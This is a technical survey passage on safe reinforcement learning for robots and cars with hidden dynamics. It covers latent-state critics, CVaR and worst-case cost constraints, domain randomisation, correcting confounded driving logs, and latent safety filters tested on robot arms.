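Earlier work on fully observed tasks used the safety critic to set λ. Hogewind and colleagues could not, because the critic's bias kept the policy from becoming safe, and standard corrections didn't help. They blame the bias on strong partial observability, the reuse of old data and the one-step Bellman update. Instead of using the critic, they adjusted λ according to the actual cost of each training episode. This corrects the policy's overall caution, but the critic still determines when the policy is cautious.

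Safe SLAC was tested on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals or push a box among hazards. The limit on total cost was 25 per episode, and each result is an average over three training runs. The main comparison was with LAMBDA, a method that samples several possible world models and trains its critics on the highest cost and the highest reward among them.

Safe SLAC found a safe policy in nearly all the tasks and earned more reward than LAMBDA in two of the easier ones. In a harder navigation task, it needed about 40% more experience to reach LAMBDA's reward, then kept improving. LAMBDA's worst-case estimates left part of the permitted cost unused, which is one way caution reduces reward. In one task, Safe SLAC trained in 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

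With a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC earned far more reward than the other methods but went slightly over the cost limit. Tripling the rate at which λ changes made the policy much safer but lowered its reward. In the box-pushing task, the policy stayed safe but made little progress. This task requires the most memory because the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to rely on its latent state. Methods that used other sensors earned much more reward there.

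In a follow-up, *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, Miranda and Bernardino replaced the safety critic's single number with an estimate of the whole distribution of costs. They tested the resulting algorithm, DS-SLAC, on four of the tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of an unconstrained algorithm. An excess cost of 0 means the policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as the unconstrained algorithm did. LAMBDA's excess cost was 0 in every task.

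| Task | LAMBDA reward | DS-SLAC reward | DS-SLAC excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, few hazards | 1.08 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Car, few hazards | 1.28 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 5.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Simple robot, many hazards | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.045 |

Miranda and Bernardino suspect that their critic overestimated costs in the two harder tasks, so that the policy stopped seeking reward. They had also hoped to train on the worst outcomes instead of the average, but this required setting λ from stored data, which made training unstable and often led to unsafe policies. They therefore went back to using the average cost of real episodes.

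These tests of Safe SLAC and DS-SLAC involved hazards outside the camera's view, not new dynamics, so they don't show whether such a latent state would record something like grip. Safe SLAC was also trained on sequences of only ten observations. Braking hard reveals how much grip the road has, but training on such short sequences does little to make the model retain that information for much longer.

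### Average, tail and worst case

An estimator will be unable to distinguish some roads even if it remembers every past observation. The designer must then choose how to combine the roads' different costs into the single number that must stay below the limit.

Domain randomisation uses the average. A simulator draws physical parameters ξ, such as friction or mass, at random for each episode, and the constraint is

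E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d

where C_ξ(π) is the expected cost of policy π under parameters ξ.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share β of episodes. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, then

CVaR_β = (1/β) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − β to 1

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts this quantity in the place of the average cost in the constraint.

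Worst-case training starts from a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible, for example given past data. The constraint has to hold for every member of the set:

max over P in 𝒫: C_P(π) ≤ d

The table applies these measures to the car that approaches at 20 m/s and brakes at 40 m, with a cost of 1 for each crash.

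| Share of icy roads | Average | Mean of the worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.15, this policy passes in both rows when judged by the average and fails in both when judged by the worst case. Under CVaR, it fails when 10% of roads are icy and passes when 1% are. With β at 20%, a policy that is certain to crash on ice passes under CVaR as long as no more than 3% of the training roads are icy. Like the average, CVaR therefore depends on how often each road appears in training.

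CVaR over episodes also does not distinguish crashes due to chance from crashes due to the road. A car that crashes at random in 10% of episodes on every road has the same CVaR as one that always crashes on the icy 10% of roads and never on the others. To separate them, a designer can average the cost for each road and then take the mean over the worst 20% of roads, which gives 0.10 for the first car and 0.50 for the second. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) similarly apply a risk measure to a distribution over possible dynamics. Their method, RAMU, needs data from only one training environment, and they report robust safety and performance across a range of altered test environments.

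### Randomised dynamics on real robots

Domain randomisation is popular because it is simple and runs well on parallel simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy trained this way can meet a cost limit in simulation but break it in reality, partly because training averages over the simulators and partly because reality may differ from all of them.

In a constructed example, one state gives both reward and cost at every step, and another gives neither. Every simulator underestimates the probability of reaching the costly state by 0.05, giving 0.55 for action A and 0.50 for action B when the real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55, training selects A, because A earns more reward and meets the limit in simulation. In reality, only B meets the limit. Changing the weights of the simulators would not help, because they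 all contain the same error.

As and colleagues then bound the real cost by the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real dynamics. That distance is unknown, so their algorithm, SPiDR, uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each step, it simulates the same action under n different sets of parameters, measures the variance v(s,a) of the resulting next states, and trains on the cost

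c(s,a) + λ v(s,a)

(Here λ is a fixed weight that the engineer chooses, not the Lagrange multiplier.)

In the car example, gentle braking at 2 m/s² leads to the same next state on both roads, so it has no penalty. Full braking for a tenth of a second is penalised because it leaves the car's speed about 0.5 m/s different between the two roads. The penalty therefore encourages the car to start braking early and gently, which is safe on either road, but it also discourages the hard braking that would reveal how much grip the road has.

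As and colleagues tested policies on a real remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and a real four-legged robot, with ten. Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the race car, because it drove more slowly and avoided overshooting the target. On the four-legged robot, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward moving from simulation to reality. RAMU, with its default settings, followed the commands in about 12% of trials on that robot and fell in the rest, though tuning might have improved this figure.

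SPiDR met the limit in all six further tasks, which used a second simulator in place of reality, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in none. In the three tasks where the team varied the number of parameter sets per step, eight or more were enough for safety, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. The method also worked in a simple balancing task with camera images, although the penalty there used the simulator's true state.

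SPiDR's guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch, which requires reality to be close to the simulated range. If no simulator includes ice, they can all make the same wrong prediction about what happens next. As and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty can keep a policy away from situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and that the best policy under domain randomisation may need history, which their policies don't use to choose actions.

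### What tail-risk and worst-case training cost

Training on CVaR is harder than training on an average. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of a whole episode has no ordinary Bellman update, because whether an episode belongs to the worst 20% depends on the cost already accumulated as well as the cost still to come. The classical solution adds a continuous variable to the state to track the accumulated cost, but the learner then gets little feedback before the episode ends. Muni and colleagues propose a version with feedback at every step, prove that their algorithm converges, and bound the error from discretising the extra variable.

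Worst-case training has to search for the most harmful dynamics as well as the best policy. As and colleagues note that the dynamics worst for cost may differ from those worst for reward, which complicates the search. The general problem is intractable, and common simplifications let the worst case differ from state to state. Suppose a drone passes one pole on its left and later another on its right. A steady crosswind can push it towards only one of them, but the simplified worst case pushes it towards both, so the resulting policy guards against a wind that cannot occur.

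Several methods now add cost limits to worst-case training. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, developed a method for large and continuous state spaces, with guarantees on worst-case reward and constraint violation at each round of training. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) reports policies that always met the worst-case limit, but on small benchmarks, one with only six states.

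The loss of reward from making policies robust varies between experiments. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) found that robust training can lead to overly conservative policies. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) similarly criticises domain randomisation because its wide parameter ranges produce robust but inefficient policies. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and considers methods that use only part of the set of possible dynamics. In tests on real robots, however, SPiDR lost little or no reward compared with ordinary domain randomisation.

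In the car example, how much the safe speed falls depends on the range of possible grip values. A car that can see 40 m ahead on a road with a grip of 0.8 can safely travel at 25.1 m/s. If the grip might be as low as 0.7, the safe speed falls to 23.4 m/s, a loss of about 6%. If it might be as low as 0.3, the safe speed is 15.3 m/s, a loss of 39%.

### When fixed caution is the better choice

A robust policy has a strong practical advantage because it does not need to identify the hidden dynamics during operation. It is cautious before it has gathered any evidence. An adaptive controller must first find out what kind of road it is on, and it still needs a safe default until then. Braking hard to test the road may come too late, and there may be no useful test for a child hidden behind a bus.

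Worst-case training also doesn't require the designer to know how common each condition is. If icy roads are more common in use than in training, the average and CVaR both change, but the worst case stays the same. A robust policy also need not change during operation, so an engineer can test the same controller that will later drive the car. When the range of hidden values is narrow, or a more cautious policy loses little reward, these advantages can easily outweigh the drawbacks.

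The protection covers only the dynamics in the chosen set. If the designer assumes a grip of at least 0.3 and the real road has 0.2, a car that approaches at the "safe" 15.3 m/s and brakes fully from 40 m still hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). Widening the set to include a grip of 0.2 would prevent this crash but would lower the speed limit on every road to 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).

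## Learning from data recorded by a controller that saw more

As in the tail-light example, a log of human driving becomes confounded when the driver reacts to something the sensors do not record, such as ice. If drivers brake harder when they see ice, hard braking will appear in the log mostly on icy roads, where crashes are also more common. The log then mixes the effect of braking with the effect of the ice, and giving the estimator a longer memory does not separate the two.

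### How a log can reverse the ranking of two actions

Suppose half of all roads are icy, and the log records how hard the driver braked but not whether there was ice. The driver brakes hard in 90% of cases on ice and 10% on dry roads. With hard braking, the risk of a crash is 0.4 on ice and 0 on a dry road. With light braking, it is 0.9 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road. On average, 1,000 drives produce these results:

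| Braking | Icy roads | Dry roads | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 180 crashes in 450 drives | 0 crashes in 50 drives | 180 in 500 (0.36) |
| Light | 45 crashes in 50 drives | 45 crashes in 450 drives | 90 in 500 (0.18) |

Hard braking is safer on both kinds of road, but in the log it has twice the crash rate of light braking. A controller that cannot see ice has to brake the same way on both kinds of road. Its crash risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20 if it always brakes hard, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 if it always brakes lightly. If it chooses the action with the lower crash rate in the log, it will brake lightly and crash in 50% of its drives, although the logged crash rate for light braking is 18%. The driver who produced the log crashed in 27% of drives.

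More data of the same kind would only make the figures of 0.36 and 0.18 more precise. We still could not tell from it whether there was ice, because the log would look the same in a world without ice where the true risk was 0.36 for hard braking and 0.18 for light braking, and the driver chose between them by tossing a coin. In that world, light braking would be the right choice.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It constructs pairs of decision problems that produce identical data but give the same new policy different total rewards, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) adds that even the complete recorded history does not generally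 identify the effect of an action.

### Offline and online statistics

Jing and Nakahira express the problem as two formulas. Let s be the visible state, a the action, w the hidden variable and π_b the policy of the recorded driver. The probability of the next visible state s′ in the log is

P_offline(s′|s,a) = Σ_w p(w|s) π_b(a|s,w) P(s′|s,a,w) / Σ_w p(w|s) π_b(a|s,w)

For a controller that cannot see w, it is

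P_online(s′|s,a) = Σ_w p(w|s) P(s′|s,a,w)

Both formulas average over the hidden variable, but with different weights. The online formula weights each value of w by how common it is, so ice gets 50% of the weight whatever the controller does. The offline formula also multiplies that weight by the probability that the driver would choose action a after seeing w. Ice therefore gets 90% of the weight among drives with hard braking and 10% among drives with light braking.

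If the driver's choice does not depend on w, the term π_b cancels and the two formulas agree, so data that a controller collects with its own sensors does not have this bias. Jing and Nakahira call the shift "spurious" because the underlying dynamics stay the same.

The paper's example is more extreme. One action is always safe when w = 0 but safe only 10% of the time when w = 1, and the two values are equally common. The recorded controller takes this action half the time when w = 0 and never when w = 1. The action is therefore always safe in the log, but a controller that takes it without seeing w stays safe only 55% of the time.

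A routine check for missing data would not catch this. Standard methods for evaluating a new policy on old data rely on two conditions (Bareinboim, 2024): no hidden variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome, and in each visible state the recorded policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy would take. In Jing and Nakahira's example, the log contains the action in a quarter of visits to the safe state, so the second condition holds, but the first fails.

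*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) tests a similar mismatch on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The agent that produced the data received all 11 numbers describing the robot's state, while the learner received all but the angle of the thigh joint. The paper reports that conservative Q-learning, a common method for learning from logs, could not correct for the missing angle.

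### A safety condition for each action

Jing and Nakahira build a safety filter that uses the online probabilities. It relies on the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode:

V^π(s,k) = P( safe now and for the next k steps | current state s, policy π )

Here, π is a reference policy chosen by the engineer, and higher values are better. To learn V with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method adds a countdown k to the state and freezes the state as soon as a failure occurs. The reward is 1 if the countdown ends in a safe state and 0 otherwise. A failed episode cannot recover, so its total reward is 0, and the expected total reward equals the probability of staying safe throughout.

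Q^π(s,k,a) is the same probability when the controller takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The filter allows an action if

Q^π(s,k,a) ≥ Σ_a′ π(a′|s) Q^π(s,k,a′)

The right-hand side is the average safety of the reference policy's actions. At least one action always passes, because the safest action is at least as safe as the average. If the proposed action fails, the filter substitutes the permitted action closest to it. The filter doesn't need to simulate the future during operation, because Q already includes the long-term risk.

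The guarantee holds because the condition permits only actions that keep the expected value of V from falling from one step to the next. At the end of an episode, V is 1 if the car stayed safe and 0 if it did not, so its average over episodes is the share that were safe. If V starts above 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk, at least a share 1 − ε of episodes will be safe.

In the braking example, suppose the reference policy brakes hard half the time and lightly otherwise. The true chance of avoiding a crash is 0.80 with hard braking and 0.50 with light braking, which averages to 0.65. A tolerance of 0.4 promises a minimum of 0.60, so this policy is good enough to start from, and the filter allows only hard braking. If the engineer calculates Q from the raw log, the chances appear to be 0.64 with hard braking and 0.82 with light braking, which averages to 0.73. The filter then allows only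 light braking, whose true chance of 0.50 is below the promised minimum.

The filter can also permit actions when none of them is safe. If a crash is unavoidable, Q is zero for every action and the filter allows them all. The protection comes from starting in a state where the reference policy is safe enough and then keeping the average from falling.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a related condition for a car approaching a junction where parked vehicles or buildings may hide pedestrians. The condition lets the safety probability fall while it is above the required level, but limits how fast it can approach that level. They estimate the probability by simulating many trips with an assumed model of pedestrians. This avoids relying on confounded logs, but the result depends on the pedestrian model. They report that in CARLA, a driving simulator,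 the method maintained long-term safety without excessive caution.

### Front-door adjustment

Jing and Nakahira's filter needs a Q-function based on online probabilities, but the log contains only offline ones. To solve this, they suggest a method from *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). The method requires the log to contain a mediator m, a measured quantity through which the action has its entire effect.

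Suppose the action is how hard the driver presses the pedal, and the mediator is the pressure that reaches the brakes. The brakes are unreliable. A hard press produces full pressure in 80% of cases and a light press in 20%, whatever the road. The share of icy roads and the driver's habits are as before. The risk of a crash now depends only on the pressure and the road: 0.4 on ice and 0 on a dry road at full pressure, and 0.9 and 0.1 at low pressure. The log shows these crash rates:

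| Pedal | Full pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard press | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Light press | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Within each row, the share of icy roads is the same at both pressures, because the ice does not affect the pressure. The two rows are equally common, so averaging down each column gives the risk due to the pressure itself, which is 0.20 for full pressure and 0.50 for low pressure. Weighting these by how often each press produces each pressure gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26 for a hard press and 0.44 for a light one. The raw log gives 0.45 for a hard press and 0.15 for a light one.

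The general formula is the front-door adjustment:

P_online(s′|s,a) = Σ_m P(m|s,a) Σ_a′ P(a′|s) P_offline(s′|s,a′,m)

Every term on the right can be estimated from the log. Shi and colleagues apply the same idea at every step of a long process, and Jing and Nakahira use it to learn the Q-function through a modified Bellman update.

The correction depends on three assumptions. The action must affect what happens next only through the mediator, no hidden variable may influence both the action and the mediator, and none may influence both the mediator and the outcome except through the recorded state and action. Brake pressure would not meet these assumptions in most modern cars, because anti-lock brakes reduce the pressure when the wheels slip, so the ice would affect the pressure directly. The log must also contain enough variation. If a hard press always produced full pressure, the log would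 have no drives with a hard press and low pressure, and the engineer could not calculate the risk of a light press.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on a week of orders from a ride-hailing company. The action was whether to offer a customer a 20% discount, and staff sometimes intervened because of storms or concerts that the data did not record. The mediator was the final discount, which also depended on other promotions. They compared a policy that offered more discounts where drivers were idle with one that offered them at random. They estimated the targeted policy's value minus the random policy's at 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.23). A standard method that ignores confounding gave −0.96 (−2.07 to 0.14).

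The reversal shows that the choice of method can change a decision based on real data. It does not prove which answer was right, because the intervals overlap slightly and nobody ran the two policies to compare the results. Shi and colleagues prefer their result partly because they expected the targeted policy to be better. Stronger support comes from their simulations, where they knew the true answer. Their method was the most accurate, and the standard method's error did not shrink to zero as the data grew.

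### What the driving simulation tested

Jing and Nakahira tested their filter on a simplified car moving along a line. At each step, the car could change its speed by −3 to +1 units, but a slippery road could cancel up to 3 units of that change. To be safe, the car had to obey a speed limit that alternated between 3 and 5 units along the road. The recorded driver saw how slippery the road was and braked harder when necessary, but the log did not include the slipperiness.

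Each episode lasted 10 steps, and the tolerated risk was 0.2, so the required safety probability was 0.8. The evaluation used 100 simulations of 100 trajectories each, with the car starting from rest. The reference policy chose each of the five actions with equal probability, while the controller accelerated as much as the safety condition allowed. With the new filter, the controller met the safety requirement. A controller with a barrier-function filter based on the offline statistics did not, although its actions satisfied the barrier condition.

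Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased Q-function instead of learning one from the log. The simulation therefore supports the filter's action condition but does not test the harder step of removing the confounding. The controllers they compared also differed in both their safety conditions and the information they used. Running the new filter with a Q-function learned from the raw log, and again with one learned through front-door adjustment, would separate the effects of these two differences. Learning from finite data would also introduce errors in Q, and the guarantee includes no margin for them.

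### Why persistent grip breaks the assumptions

Jing and Nakahira assume that, given the current visible state, the hidden variable is independent of everything that happened earlier. In their simulation, the chance of a slippery road depends only on the car's position, and the slipperiness is redrawn at every step. This could describe scattered patches of ice, but it excludes a road whose grip stays the same throughout an episode.

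If a car has just slid at one junction on an icy road, its risk with hard braking at the next is 0.4, but the memoryless model would still give 0.20. Adding the slide to the visible state would provide evidence about the ice but would not make the assumption true, because the assumption also requires the current grip to be independent of the earlier grip, and on such a road they are the same. The assumption could hold only if the visible state already revealed the grip.

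Kausik and colleagues show that when hidden variables persist, fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from a log, can be wrong by an amount proportional to the length of the episode. This can happen even with unlimited data from a controller that never reacted to the hidden variable. When the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each episode, they instead group the recorded episodes by their dynamics and evaluate the policy in each group. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, their method significantly outperformed methods that ignored the hidden variable. A controller would still have to identify its own group during operation.

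### Proxies

The most direct correction is to record what the driver saw. If the cars that collect the data carry a grip sensor, the engineer can calculate the risk on icy and dry roads separately and average the two using the online weights. This works even if the cars that later use the controller have no such sensor.

A noisy measurement of the ice is harder to use. Suppose a roadside thermometer shows "cold" on 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones. If the engineer treats the reading as the true road condition, the estimated risks are 0.33 for hard braking and 0.23 for light braking. These estimates still wrongly rank hard braking as riskier, because the driver had more accurate information about the road than the thermometer provides.

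Proximal methods use two such measurements, known as proxies. Miao, Qi and Zhang (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models*, require one proxy W that is linked to the action only through the state and the hidden variable, and another, Z, that is linked to the reward only through them. For a single decision with outcome Y, the engineer looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

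E[ h(W,a) | Z,a ] = E[ Y | Z,a ]

and then estimates the effect of action a as the average of h(W,a) over all roads. In the braking example, Y is 1 for a crash, W is the thermometer reading, and Z might be the driver's speed on the previous stretch of road. Z sorts the drives into groups with different shares of ice, and h has to reproduce the crash rate in each group. For hard braking, h is 0.53 when the thermometer shows "cold" and −0.13 when it doesn't. These values are not probabilities, but their average is the correct risk of 0.20.

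Miao and colleagues note that the recorded history can sometimes serve as Z. The proxies must carry enough information about the hidden variable for a bridge function to exist, and each must have only the permitted links. In the braking example, the previous speed would not qualify if it also made the brakes less effective by heating them.

Bennett and Kallus extended the approach to a sequence of decisions in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They tested it on simulated sepsis treatment in which the doctor knew whether a patient had diabetes but the data only partly recorded this. Earlier clinical observations served as one proxy and current ones as the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where simpler estimators failed.

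### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that changes the action but affects what happens next only through that action. In a car, the instrument could be a chime that sounds at random and reminds the driver to brake. Suppose the chime makes hard braking 10 percentage points more common on both icy and dry roads, and the overall crash rate falls from 27% to 24%. Dividing the 3-point fall by the 10-point increase gives an estimate that hard braking lowers the probability of a crash by 0.30, which matches the true difference between 0.50 and 0.20.

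If the chime instead affected drivers only on dry roads, raising hard braking there from 10% to 30%, hard braking would again become 10 points more common overall, but the crash rate would fall only to 26%. The same calculation would then give 0.10, which is the benefit on dry roads alone. Using an instrument therefore requires further assumptions about how the hidden variable interacts with the action.

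*Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the hidden variable enters the dynamics as added noise. Fu and colleagues avoid that restriction but still require memoryless hidden variables, and they tested their method on simulated data modelled on kidney transplant records. An engineer usually has to plan for an instrument before collecting the log, because ordinary driving data may contain nothing that changes the braking at random.

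### Bounds when no correction is available

Without a mediator, proxies or an instrument, an engineer can assume a limit on how strongly the driver reacted to the hidden variable, then calculate the range of possible risks. Kausik and colleagues express this limit as a number Γ of at least 1, the largest factor by which the odds of an action after seeing the hidden variable may differ from the overall odds in the log. Γ = 1 means the driver ignored the variable. In the braking example, the odds of hard braking are 9 to 1 on ice and 1 to 1 overall, so Γ must be at least 9.

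| Assumed limit | Risk of hard braking | Risk of light braking |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.27 to 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Γ = 9 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
| True risk | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With Γ = 9, each range contains its action's true risk, but the ranges overlap too much to show which action is safer. A cautious controller that picks the action with the lower maximum risk would choose light braking. The true risk of light braking, 0.50, is within the bound of 0.54, but hard braking would have been much safer. With Γ = 2, neither range contains its action's true risk, and the ranges never rank light braking as the more dangerous action. The right value of Γ can't be determined from the log alone, so it has to be justified from knowledge of how the drivers behaved.

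Longer episodes make the ranges wider. Kausik and colleagues show that when Γ is slightly above 1, the unavoidable uncertainty grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, and the bounds they prove for their methods grow with the square of that number. These bounds require memoryless hidden variables. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues study a narrower case in which confounding affects only one decision in the sequence.

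Bounds can still reduce the amount of new driving a controller needs. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), Bruns-Smith and Zhou use bounds from a confounded log to initialise learning through direct interaction. The new data is free of confounding because the learner chooses its own actions. Initialising with the uncorrected estimates severely worsened performance during this learning. A car still needs a safety filter or a restricted test track for the new drives, because a controller that initially prefers light braking will crash on ice before it collects enough data to correct the mistake.

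## Checking whether the observations carry the safety information

An engineer working with camera images has no list of the quantities the sensors record or omit, and a latent state learned from those images does not show what is missing. The engineer can look for omissions before deploying the controller, mainly by comparing the latent state with safety labels from a better source.

### Safety filters on a latent state

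Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter combines a world model, a reachability value and a failure classifier ℓ(z), which is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.

To train the classifier, people or a simulator label recorded observations as safe or failed, and training minimises

mean over safe observations of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over failed observations of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

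where δ is a small positive number. The first term reaches zero when every safe observation scores at least δ, and the second when every failed one scores −δ or lower. The classifier then serves as the margin function for the reachability value, which the filter learns from runs simulated by the world model. In one experiment these runs lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the training data. This stage causes no new real failures, but the recorded data must already contain some, since the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

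Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They scored each filter's safe and unsafe classifications with F1, which combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The filter that used images scored 0.984, and one that used the car's true position scored 0.987. In tests from 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240 and the position-based filter in 246.

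In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the failure classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the reachability value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%. In a test on hardware, a real arm lifted an open bag of sweets using a policy that had learned a bad grasp. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet.

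The cameras showed the obstacle and the tipping blocks directly. They did not show the sweets inside the bag, but the bag's shape and movement apparently revealed enough. The same filter worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which have stiffer bags and sweets of a different weight. With one kind, it began to override the movement but did not stop the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the unfamiliar bags well but that the transition model mispredicted how they would move.

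A later version replaces the abrupt switch to the fallback policy with the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. It raised the rate of safely completed tasks on a real arm from 38% to 80%. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They explicitly assume that the observation alone is enough to identify a failure, and the whole approach relies on this assumption.

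### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when the observations lack safety information. They call it an estimation gap when the observations do not show whether the system is currently breaking the safety rule, and a prediction gap when the observations show a failure once it has happened but do not let the controller foresee it. The car on a road of unknown grip has a prediction gap, because the camera clearly shows a collision when it happens, but the speed and distance beforehand are not enough to predict it.

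To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the wax required to stay below 72 °C. A thermal camera measures the wax's temperature, while a colour camera shows only some of the melting. The researchers recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down, and used the thermal images to label them automatically. They then trained one filter on colour images alone and another on both colour and thermal images.

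In the test, the robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. Over 20 trials, the filter with the thermal camera lifted the pan every time. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials. It intervened, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was.

A simulated version shows how such a policy can arise. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region and cools outside it, and its heat must stay below a limit. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the region. The filter with thermal images learned to accelerate out of the region before the vehicle overheated. The colour-only filter learned to stop inside the region, where the vehicle overheats, because its images showed failure only after the vehicle left.

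Kim and colleagues created a prediction gap using an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A robot arm tilted the bottle over a plate, and a run counted as a failure once more than five grains had visibly spilled. The camera shows the spill clearly but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of whether it is full before any rice falls. The training data consisted of 650 runs, half with an empty bottle.

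The robot then tilted a filled bottle 50 times with the filter switched off. The camera-only world model predicted a failure probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with the touch sensor did so for only one. Every bottle in this test was full, but a low probability is reasonable when the observations don't show whether a bottle is full.

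### Measuring what an observation reveals

The first of two diagnostics in the study measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the current safety label Y. Information theory calls this quantity mutual information:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the observation. If a share p of the labels are "unsafe", it equals −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is difficult to compute for images, so Kim and colleagues use a lower bound in which a trained predictor Q takes the place of the true probabilities:

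I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log Q(Y|X) ]

The engineer starts with recorded runs that the world model has not trained on. The model's encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. The engineer uses 80% of the data to train a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of "unsafe", and another 10% to rescale the probe's output so that its probabilities are neither overconfident nor underconfident. On the last 10%, the engineer averages the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, adds H(Y), the entropy of the labels, and divides the result by H(Y). A score of 0 means the images were no more useful than knowing how common failures are, and 1 means they let the probe identify every label with certainty.

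The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, and 10% of roads are icy. A situation is labelled unsafe if the car can no longer stop in time. A probe that receives only speed and distance can do no better than predict a 0.10 probability of being unsafe every time. Its average log probability is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, which is exactly −H(Y), so its score is 0. If its predictions are converted into verdicts, the probe labels every situation safe and is right in 90% of cases.

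The robot experiments show the same effect. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases.

| Measure | Wax, colour camera | Wax, thermal camera | Rice, colour camera | Rice, touch sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.687 |
| Normalised information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.962 | 0.221 |

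The colour camera's accuracy at detecting overheated wax is only about ten percentage points lower than the thermal camera's, but it provides less than a third as much normalised information. Balanced accuracy also shows much of this difference and is easier to compute. The wax figures are rough because they come from only 40 recorded runs, a tenth of which were used for the final score.

The rice figures show that this test cannot detect a prediction gap. The colour camera scores 0.962 because it recognises rice on the plate, but its model failed to predict most of the spills. An engineer who ranked the sensors by this score would discard the touch sensor, the one that made the spills predictable.

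A linear probe may score low because the camera does not record the hidden quantity, because the encoder dropped it, or because the latent state contains it in a form the probe cannot extract. The score does not distinguish these cases, and only the first calls for a new sensor.

### Predicting safety labels without new observations

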